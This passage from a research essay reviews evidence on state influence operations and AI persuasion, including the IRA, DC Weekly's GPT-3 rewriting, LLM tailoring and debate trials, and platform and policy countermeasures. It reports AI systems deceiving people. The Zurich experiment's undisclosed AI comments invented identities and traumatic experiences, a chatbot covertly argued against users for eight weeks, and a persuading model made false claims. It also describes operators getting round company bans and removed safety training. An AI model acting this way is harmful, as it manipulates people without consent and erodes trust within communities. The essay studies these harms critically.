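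Other researchers have measured hostility with a single score. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) analysed over 56 million posts from 42,405 accounts and concluded that campaigns use toxic language selectively. That conclusion may well be true, but a toxicity score would not distinguish an insult to a religion from an insult to a foreign ministry.

Ferrara's data contain only the operators' posts, so they can't show whether ordinary users' hostile posts had a similar mix. *Framing Influence* (Feehan, 2026) found that the language features most strongly associated with IRA tweets overlap heavily with those of legitimate American political speech, which means that many people who sound like IRA trolls are sincere.

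### A Russian site before and after it adopted AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is a study of DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and Russia's state broadcaster RT, and changed little besides the name of the source. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the published text sometimes included the model's notes about its instructions.

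After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues left the two months before the switch out of that baseline because the site had slowed down then, and including them would have overstated AI's effect.

It is not obvious why AI would have raised output, since copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. The model may have helped in other ways, since it could translate Russian articles and it scored stories for importance, which probably helped the operators choose among them. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed inside the operation at the same time.

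They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a topic model to estimate each article's mixture of 28 topics and calculated the entropy of that mixture. An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article mixes more topics more evenly. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, the score measures variety within each article, so a site with one article devoted entirely to each of the 28 topics would average 0. The site's wider range of sources is more direct evidence that its coverage broadened.

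The articles' subjects also changed. A classifier's average confidence that an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and for crime it rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Guns and crime divide Americans, so the operators may have chosen them deliberately, but the shift could also have been a side effect of using different sources. The leaked notes mention a slant in favour of Republicans and against American support for Ukraine, but no study of what readers were arguing about.

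Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine, ten from before the switch to GPT-3 and ten from after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible either way. The GPT-3 articles were therefore roughly as persuasive as the copied ones, which professional propagandists and partisan journalists had written. A current model would probably write better, but the study doesn't show how much that would affect persuasion.

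Survey participants are also paid to read. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The routine AI articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. If so, AI helped by giving a few invented stories a more convincing setting, and their spread depended on people with large audiences.

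### Estimates of effect

None of this shows whether an operation changed anyone's attitudes. To find out, researchers have linked surveys to records of what people saw or did online. These studies are observational. The researchers did not decide who saw the posts, so people who saw many of them may already have differed from those who saw few.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) followed 1,496 Americans through the 2016 election. The participants shared their Twitter account names and answered surveys in April and October, and the researchers collected the tweets that had probably appeared in their feeds. The researchers tested whether survey answers changed more among people who received more tweets from the Internet Research Agency.

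A study of Twitter users during the 2016 US election found no meaningful relationship between exposure to tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) and people's views on eight issues, their ideology or their votes. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant received about four IRA tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news outlets and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, received about nine times as many IRA tweets as Democrats or independents did.

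The absence of a significant relationship doesn't prove there was no effect, so Eady and colleagues also calculated how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 6 points on a 100-point scale if answers had a standard deviation of 30. A smaller change could still matter in a close election. For voting, they estimated a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a range from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each, and losing all three would have cost him the election.

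The study's results on "polarization" are weaker evidence about division than they might seem, because Eady and colleagues measured how far apart participants thought Trump and Clinton were on the issues, not how much they disliked the other side. They also had few heavily exposed people to study, since only about 15 participants (1%) received 70% of the IRA tweets. The study therefore provides little evidence about the Black and progressive users whom the IRA also targeted, and it doesn't cover Facebook or Instagram.

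In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) found that interacting with IRA accounts had no significant effect on any of six outcomes. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October 2017 and again in November. Two of the outcomes measured hostility, by asking how warmly people felt towards the other party and whether they would mind having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues. The other four covered political opinions and which political accounts people followed.

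However, only 44 participants interacted with an IRA account for the first time between the two surveys. In a simple comparison of those 44 with the other 1,106, the margin of error would be about 0.3 standard deviations. If changes in warmth had a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, the study would have had a roughly even chance of missing a 6-point effect, nearly three times the fall in hostility after the America in One Room discussions. Bail and colleagues repeated the analysis over two years, with up to 213 people who had interacted with the IRA, and again found no effect, but they could measure only ideology over that period.

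The timing was also unfavourable because Twitter had already suspended many IRA accounts by late 2017, and the number active each day had fallen from about 300 to 100. Merely following someone who mentioned an IRA account could count as an "interaction". The people most likely to interact already followed mostly their own side, so they may have had little room to become more partisan.

Eady and colleagues covered the election but didn't measure hostility, while Bail and colleagues measured hostility among a few dozen people a year after it. Both studies make it unlikely that IRA tweets dramatically changed the average user's views, but neither comes close to ruling out that the tweets made a small group noticeably more bitter.

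Some other studies do report effects. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that found that the frequency and tone of people's tweets changed after IRA accounts contacted them. The working paper describes these findings as correlational. The people the IRA chose to contact may already have been changing their behaviour, for instance because they were becoming more interested in the election.

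The strongest challenge to the null results comes from *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, a study that used a browser tool to record the advertisements people saw in 2016 and then checked official records of whether they voted. Advertisements discouraging voting, some of them from the IRA, mostly reached non-white voters in contested states. People who saw them were about 1.9 percentage points less likely to vote on average, and the difference was about 17% among those the advertisers had targeted most precisely.

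An average can hide an effect like this. If a group made up 11% of the people studied and its turnout fell by 17 points while everyone else's stayed the same, average turnout would fall by only 1.9 points. Recording what people saw is also better than guessing it from the accounts they follow. But 17% is very large for online advertising, and the advertisers may have targeted people who were already less likely to vote. Some of the advertisements came from other sources, so the figure is not an estimate of the IRA's effect.

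*Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) estimates that seeing pro-European posts made Twitter users 22 percentage points more likely to post pro-European messages later. The figure for pro-Russian posts was 52 points, but only 21 users in that analysis had seen such posts. The stated margin of error of 0.02 points is too small to be believable for so few people. The study also counts posts from anyone, not just covert accounts. In addition, people who follow supporters of one side probably already share their views.

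Better data on exposure are becoming available. *Foreign Influence Campaigns*, a page by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a 2026 study of 49 deceptive networks active during the 2020 American elections. The networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users (15% of the platform's active American adults) and at least 3 million Instagram users (2%). Some of the networks were only after money.

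Eady and colleagues also suggest that the IRA may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. Years of argument over whether Russia had decided the 2016 election may have made people more willing to believe that later elections were fraudulent. Their data can't test this, because people who never saw an IRA tweet could still lose trust by reading the news. If exposed and unexposed users lost trust equally, comparing the two groups would show no difference.

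## What experiments show about tailored and hostile messages

Randomized experiments avoid the main weakness of the observational studies of the Internet Research Agency, because chance decides who sees a message.

Most political experiments on tailored or hostile messages measure persuasion, and many test whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive. Few measure whether hostile content increases dislike between groups, although that effect matters more for a campaign meant to divide.

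### Tailored messages and generic ones

If researchers compare people who read a tailored message with people who read nothing, they measure the effects of the message and the tailoring together. To isolate the tailoring, they have to show another group a good generic message.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) surveyed the public to find out which messages worked best on which kinds of people. They then showed some participants a message chosen to suit people like them, and others the single message that had done best overall. On immigration, the targeted messages were more than twice as persuasive as the single best one, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, but the advantage depended on the issue. MIT News reported that matching messages to one personal attribute worked as well as matching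 them to several, so a campaign may gain little from detailed profiles.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 American participants ten questions about themselves, including their age, religion and party. Most then read an argument of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, for one of four policy positions. Compared with reading nothing, a generic argument raised support by 6.20 percentage points, an argument tailored to the participant by 4.83, and an argument tailored to somebody with different attributes by 3.12. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored arguments could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23). Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a reader instead of one also made no clear difference.

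A study that compared the tailored arguments only with no argument would have found an effect of almost five points and might have attributed it to tailoring.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on crude ideas of what different groups believe. It had to guess what would appeal to an elderly Catholic Democrat, for example, whereas Tappin and colleagues knew how similar people had reacted to each message. This could explain why tailoring helped in one study and not in the other. If so, opinion mining might help somewhat with tailoring, because it also starts from what people have really said. But a forum's old posts show only what its members think, and a campaign would still have to guess how they would react to a new message.

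In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with critics that their own result does not prove that AI tailoring fails, because they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it.

Studies that match messages to personality have found more evidence that tailoring works. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological traits influenced their attitudes and intentions. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching an advertisement's style to its readers' personalities would move about 2,500 more of every 100,000 people past the midpoint of a persuasion scale. The scale measured how persuasive people found the advertisement, which may not reflect whether it changed their minds.

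### Debates and conversations

A chatbot can answer objections, so tailoring might be more useful in a conversation than in a single message. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

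When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would come to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in a debate with a human who lacked them. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81) when the two weren't equally persuasive. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

This result shows that a tailored AI can beat an untailored human, which could be because of the tailoring or because of the AI. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues said this was a calculation error. They still estimate that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The P value rose from 0.04 to 0.07, so evidence that was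 already weak is now a little weaker.

The advantage over human debaters was also uncertain on the topics people felt most strongly about, which are the ones a divisive campaign would probably choose.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit from tailoring. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In some conversations the model knew the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and some models had also learned from data on people's demographics and politics. Tailoring added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point. A typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation, so tailoring contributed about a twentieth of the effect.

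Even in an "untailored" conversation, where the chatbot knows nothing about the person beforehand, it adapts to what the person says. If a resident says that the new library is too far from the bus stop, for example, the chatbot will talk about buses. The experiment therefore measured what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and adapting to the person might account for some of that difference.

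*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. According to PsyPost (2026), the facts and claims were the same in every condition, and participants moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points whichever version they saw. A conversation may therefore persuade people mainly because it gives the AI room to make more arguments.

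| Study | Format | Tailored to | Compared with | Result for tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Pretested message | Type of person | Best single message | Over twice as persuasive on immigration |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 200-word argument | Individual | Generic argument | 1.4 points worse, possibly by chance |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | Individual | Same AI without personal facts | 49% higher odds, possibly by chance |
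| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Conversation | Individual | Untailored conversation | 0.43 points better |
| Argyle and colleagues | Message or conversation | Individual | Generic message | No clear difference |

The one study that found a large advantage matched pretested messages to types of people. This is closer to writing for a faction than the other designs are, but people of the same type can belong to different factions. Two retired homeowners of the same party, for example, can be on opposite sides of the library dispute. None of the five studies tailored a message to what a particular community was arguing about.

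### Why AI persuades people

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. An instruction to appeal to people's moral values did worse than the plain one. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

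When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a different model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy may have dropped because a model that has to make 25 claims in one conversation runs out of accurate ones.

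Some of the effect lasts. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained.

AI can now persuade people better than experts can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour, so the results extend beyond survey answers.

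The AI's advantage over debaters came largely from writing longer replies faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received eight hours of coaching. An operator posing as a resident might lose most of this advantage, because a neighbour who answered every post with 300 words of statistics would seem odd. Even so, every account the operator ran would argue about as well as a coached champion debater, at very little cost.

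Some language models are also more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Hostile messages may not benefit much from these abilities. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, an AI that had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments changed people's beliefs much less than other versions did. An AI that supplied relevant facts without trying to persuade anyone did about as well as one that tried to persuade. Insults and accusations contain little evidence, so they would probably change few minds about the library, but they could still damage relations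 between the people arguing about it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation or read a political message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used a normal chatbot, and a third used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

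Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. (The gap looks larger in percentage points. In standard deviations, the open conversation had about eleven times the effect.)

This is probably the best evidence so far that laboratory results overstate the danger of AI persuasion. But it doesn't show that hiding the intent made the arguments weaker. Other experiments suggest that openness either reduces persuasion or makes little difference:

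- *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was biased against their party cut its effect by 28%.
- *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade also made it less persuasive.
- In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect.

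If openness doesn't help a persuader, the most likely reason the open conversation did better is that it was entirely about the policy. The covert chatbot had to wait for people to mention a subject that many of them may rarely have discussed.

A covert account on a forum could go straight to the threads about the old branch. But it would have to compete with other posters for readers' attention, and few readers would give it the nine minutes that the average participant spent talking to the AI in the 2025 British study. If 1% of a town's residents had such a conversation and each moved by 9 points, average opinion in the town would move by 0.09 points.

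Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that assessments should consider whether people receive a message as well as whether they accept it. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concluding that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. That conclusion seems too strong for small communities, which hardly anyone monitors, but it is fair for elections, where many people have looked for such evidence.

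### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The users had not agreed to take part. The researchers used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments, without disclosing that an AI had written them. For some comments, a language model first used the past posts of the person it was answering to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.

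The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The draft paper was removed from the web, and the study's principal investigator received a formal warning.

The moderators later released the comments with Reddit's permission, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or membership of a group, in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. These identities and experiences were invented, including some accounts' claims to have lived through trauma. People who had come to the forum for an honest argument had no chance to refuse to take part.

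The experiment's main result, according to *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025), was that AI comments outperformed humans at changing minds. This would be very weak evidence even if the paper on the experiment had not been withdrawn.

The study measured success by the "delta", a mark that users award to a comment that has changed their view. A delta doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted. People on this forum have volunteered to reconsider an opinion, so they are probably easier to persuade than people elsewhere. The human commenters also chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, so a comparison with them is much weaker evidence than one between randomly assigned groups.

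The experiment is even less informative about tailoring. It had three versions: generic comments, comments tailored to the inferred traits, and comments from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. The released data do not show which comment belongs to which version, so outsiders cannot check whether tailoring helped. If AI comments did outperform human ones, the invented life stories might be the reason. Nobody measured whether the comments made the forum more divided.

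The experiment does show that AI-written comments can pass as worthwhile contributions to a serious forum, since real users awarded deltas to them. This finding is more modest than the headline, but it is relevant to Schroeder and colleagues' claim that AI agents could join a community and stay there.

### Hostile posts and dislike of the other party

The most direct experiment on hostile content did not deceive anyone in this way. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X and agreed to install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, opposition to cooperating with it and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers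 counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension pushed hostile posts down the feeds of some participants and added more to the feeds of others. Each group had a control group whose feeds stayed the same. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Change to the feed | Participants, including controls | Effect on warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
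|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 | +0.15 to +4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak, but together they are more convincing because the effects were similar in size and went in the expected directions. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar answers. Although participants knew they were in an experiment, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Researchers can therefore get realistic results from people who have consented, which weakens one possible defence of the Zurich experiment.

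An effect of two degrees is small for any one person, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that it equals about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. It is also about as large as the improvement after the America in One Room discussions (0.21 on a 10-point scale). The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the coldness lasted. Anger and sadness rose while people were reading, but emotions did not differ significantly afterwards.

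These results help interpret the null findings about the Internet Research Agency. Bail and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of 6 points, so they would probably have missed one of 2.5.

These results don't show that an operator could achieve the same effect. The extension controlled what people saw, and it added about 11 hostile posts a day to the average participant's feed. The average participant in the study by Eady and colleagues received only about four tweets a day from the Internet Research Agency at the height of the 2016 campaign, and not all of those were hostile. A platform can easily show millions of people 11 hostile posts a day by changing its ranking system, but an operator with a few hundred unpopular accounts cannot. An operator could reach that number much more easily on a small forum where members read nearly everything.

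The extra posts also came from real users, and the researchers chose ones that matched each participant's politics. The posts were hostile in a general way and concerned national parties, so the experiment does not show whether posts about a library would make residents dislike neighbours they know from other parts of life.

One secondary finding was that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, and that adding hostile posts did not significantly change how often people liked or shared posts. This matters for operators who judge messages by the reaction they get, as the Social Design Agency planned to do. If the finding holds more widely, an operator who kept the posts with the most likes would not necessarily keep the most divisive ones.

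### Trials of AI-written content

Trials from 2026 that measure how AI-written text affects hostility have mostly tested whether it can reduce it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) found that it can. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared people who wrote political arguments with and without an AI partner, and found no overall benefit from the AI. People who argued for their own side became slightly less hostile with an AI partner than without one, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.058).

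*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) comes closest to testing divisive AI content. American partisans talked with chatbots that spoke for their own party or the other one. Some chatbots took the position participants would expect, so that the other party's chatbot disagreed with them, while others took an unexpected one. Polarization was lower after the surprising conversations than after the predictable ones, but this comparison cannot show whether the surprising ones reduced hostility or the predictable ones increased it. If the predictable ones increased it, an operator could cause some division without opinion mining, just by having fake partisans behave like stereotypes.

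An operator could also try to push factions apart by making each side more certain of its own view. Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI can do this. In a trial before the 2024 American election, a six-minute chat with a bot that shared a voter's preference strengthened that preference, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which reports a trial with 1,968 participants, found no such strengthening. People who already hold a strong view have little room to move further in the same direction, so a survey might miss some strengthening. AI seems better at moving people towards the other side. In the election trial, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved more than two points towards him.

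These results may understate the risk from covert accounts, because participants generally knew they were talking to an AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people felt less animosity towards the other side when they believed its message came from an AI rather than a person. A fake account claims to be a person, so if it insults the residents who want to keep the old branch, they may conclude that real neighbours despise them, as they would have no reason to do if they knew the insult came from a chatbot.

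### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests whether opinion mining helps anyone divide a community. The tailoring studies measured persuasion and based their tailoring on personal traits. Piccardi and colleagues measured hostility, but used the same general definition of a hostile post for everyone. The Zurich researchers mined people's posts, but only to infer their personal characteristics, not what their community was arguing about.

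A suitable trial would compare two ways of choosing a framing for the same dispute. Software would choose one after analysing the community's posts, and an experienced person, such as a long-standing moderator, would choose the other without the software. The same writer would produce messages of equal length from both. Some participants would see one message, some the other, and some an unrelated post. Afterwards, researchers would measure how warmly the factions felt towards each other and how willing they were to work together.

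uplift = division caused by the software's framing − division caused by the person's framing

Comparing each message with the unrelated post would show whether either did any harm. Without the experienced person's message, the trial could show that mined framings are divisive but not that the mining made them so, since anyone familiar with the town might have picked the same ones.

Such a trial would need almost 6,000 people to detect a one-degree difference between the two framings, if people's answers varied as much as they did in the experiment on X. That is about eleven times as many people as were in the part of that experiment that tested extra hostile posts, including the controls. Few town forums have that many members, so the researchers would need to combine results from many communities, each with its own dispute and moderator.

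Researchers would also have to justify trying to make people dislike their neighbours. Piccardi and colleagues did something similar, but their participants consented, the experiment lasted a week, and the posts were already circulating. New messages designed to split a real community would be harder to defend. A safer experiment would ask the software and the moderator each to find the framing most likely to bring the factions together. This would test the most doubtful premise, that the software understands a community better than an experienced member does. The result might not fully apply to divisive messages, because software could be good at finding common ground but poor at predicting what will offend people.

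## Countermeasures and their costs

No trial has measured how much opinion mining helps campaign operators, but platforms, AI companies and governments already try to hinder its misuse. They restrict access to posts and AI models, target the money and websites behind campaigns, and limit how far messages spread. Most of these measures also burden people who have done nothing wrong, and there is often better evidence of the burdens than of the benefits.

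### Limits on collecting posts

An operator can't measure what divides a community without reading its posts, so a platform can hinder the operator by charging for bulk access or capping downloads. *The post-API age of social media data access*, a researcher's notes on a 2024 paper, lists an initial price of $210,000 a month for access to X in 2023 and a cap of 100,000 records a day on TikTok's research tool. In *The Data Transparency Crisis*, the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ says the data it needs would cost $72,500 under X's 2026 rules, but that a cap of 2 million posts a month would make the work impossible anyway. Under that cap, Ferrara would have needed over a year to collect the 25 million tweets in the study of seven state-backed campaigns.

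These caps would slow down a company like GoLaxy, whose weekly report on Taiwan covered more than 600,000 items. They would hardly affect someone interested in a single town, because ten thousand posts about a library are a tenth of TikTok's daily allowance. An operator can also copy pages without permission, which most universities would not let their staff do. Reddit closed public access to a large archive of its posts in 2023, but copies still circulate. There is no good evidence that such limits have stopped an influence operation.

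The damage to research is easier to show. According to Tech Policy Press, a 2023 survey found that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X. In 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow public posts. Its replacement has tighter restrictions and no real-time tracking, which would make it harder to spot a covert campaign while it was running. CrowdTangle also had gaps. *Seeing like an API* (Cullen, Ellison and Pasquetto, 2026) reports interviews with 20 academic users, who had to work around limits such as minimum follower counts. Such minimums leave out the small communities where a divisive campaign might do the most harm.

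The European Union's Digital Services Act makes access to platform data depend on who is asking and why, so in principle a university team can get data that a contractor with the same software cannot. The access rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to European Commission guidance (2025), researchers who want public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and take only what they need to study risks to society. For non-public data, they must also belong to a research institution and pass a vetting process, which opened on 29 October 2025.

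Few researchers have used the new route. The European Commission reported that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which combined a survey with interviews of 19 researchers, found significant problems with access to public data as well. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) found that outsiders still could not check important parts of how X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta moderate and promote content. The EU has begun to enforce the rules, fining X €120 million partly for giving researchers too little access (*Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, 2026). The Act does little for researchers in most other countries, and it doesn't cover a town forum.

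Vetting seems better than a high price for data access, since $72,500 is easier for a state-funded operator to pay than for a doctoral student. But vetting protects only data that operators can't get some other way.

### What AI companies can refuse

AI companies forbid covert influence campaigns, train their models to refuse some requests and ban accounts that break the rules. Refusals work best when a request is objectionable in itself. For example, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, but it wrote comments about data centres and electricity prices for the same operators. Many Americans share the views in those comments and might ask for help expressing them, so refusing such requests would mostly affect ordinary citizens.

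The same difficulty applies to analysis, because moderators and provocateurs ask the same questions about a forum. Refusing to answer them would deprive moderators of a useful tool, but answering everyone could also help provocateurs.

Companies therefore have to look for patterns across many requests. OpenAI noticed that the operators wrote in Chinese while posing as Americans, hid their location to get around its ban on users in China, and uploaded work reports about their fake accounts. Banning them delayed the operators somewhat and made the campaign public, but it did not stop them from opening new accounts or using another company's model. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

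Developers have less control over models that anyone can download. They can't ban users or see what they ask, and people can remove the safety training, as someone had done with the model that produced misinformation in 80% of NATO's tests. China's "cyber special operations" favour Chinese models that run on the operators' own computers, so OpenAI found it ironic that the data centre operators used American AI at all. Governments could try to restrict downloadable models, but copies of the existing ones would remain. Researchers would also lose tools that they can inspect and run without sending private posts to a company.

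Looking for patterns also means examining what users write. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying to let companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. Such exchanges could help investigators connect a chatbot account to a network of fake accounts, but they could also expose a resident who used a chatbot to draft a speech against a data centre. Many people would stop using chatbots for politics if they feared being exposed in this way.

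### Advertising rules, sanctions and seizures

Under an EU regulation that took full effect in October 2025, political advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people supplied the data and separately agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions. Each advertisement must carry a label naming who paid for it, and sponsors from outside the EU can't advertise in the three months before a vote.

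These rules would have prohibited much of the Internet Research Agency's targeting on Facebook. But an operator that already lies about its identity may ignore them, so they depend on platforms checking who is paying. They also don't cover unpaid posts by people expressing their own views, which operators posing as local residents pretend to be. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This closed one route to operators, but it also deprived small parties and charities of a cheap way to reach voters, and they tend to have fewer followers than established politicians.

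Sanctions and seizures target the operators. In September 2024, the Justice Department seized 32 domains from the Doppelganger campaign. Payments for the sites broke money-laundering law because the US had already sanctioned the Social Design Agency, and the copies of real newspapers infringed trademarks. The department did not have to prove that anything on the sites was false. This approach is attractive because it does not target the opinions on the sites. The Treasury sanctioned ten more people and two organizations the same day.

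The seizure's most lasting benefit may be the affidavit, which made public a great deal about how the agency worked. The seizure didn't stop the agency, which was still operating in 2026, and Pamment and Tsurtsumia found that it had even turned countermeasures to its advantage. Sanctions may do more damage to a company that needs Western customers or suppliers than to one that depends on Kremlin contracts. In *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), FDD, a Washington research institute, calls for sanctions on Chinese influence contractors and the officials who hire them. Some of those contractors have ordinary commercial businesses, so the threat of sanctions might deter them more.

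The US has closed several of the offices that tracked foreign influence campaigns. According to Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns*, the State Department's Global Engagement Center lost its funding in December 2024 and its successor closed in April 2025. The Director of National Intelligence then planned to scale down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its work elsewhere. The Justice Department had already disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence in February 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the State Department closure by arguing that the office had helped to censor Americans. A government unit that tells platforms which posts look foreign could be used for censorship, but without such units the public depends more on companies like OpenAI, which choose what to publish and have their own interests.

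Taiwan relies on volunteers and charities to counter Chinese influence operations. In the Taipei Times, the governance specialist Tom Wilson credits groups such as Doublethink Lab with responding quickly during the 2024 election. Because these groups depend on foreign donors, they have stayed independent of Taiwan's parties but also small, and funding cuts have already closed one organization in the region, Asia Fact Check Lab. Wilson thinks Taiwan can't answer every campaign individually and should spend more on prevention, including media education and rules for platforms. France has a government agency that counters foreign influence operations, but Taiwan would find it difficult to copy because its parties disagree bitterly about Chinese interference.

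### Moderators and fake accounts

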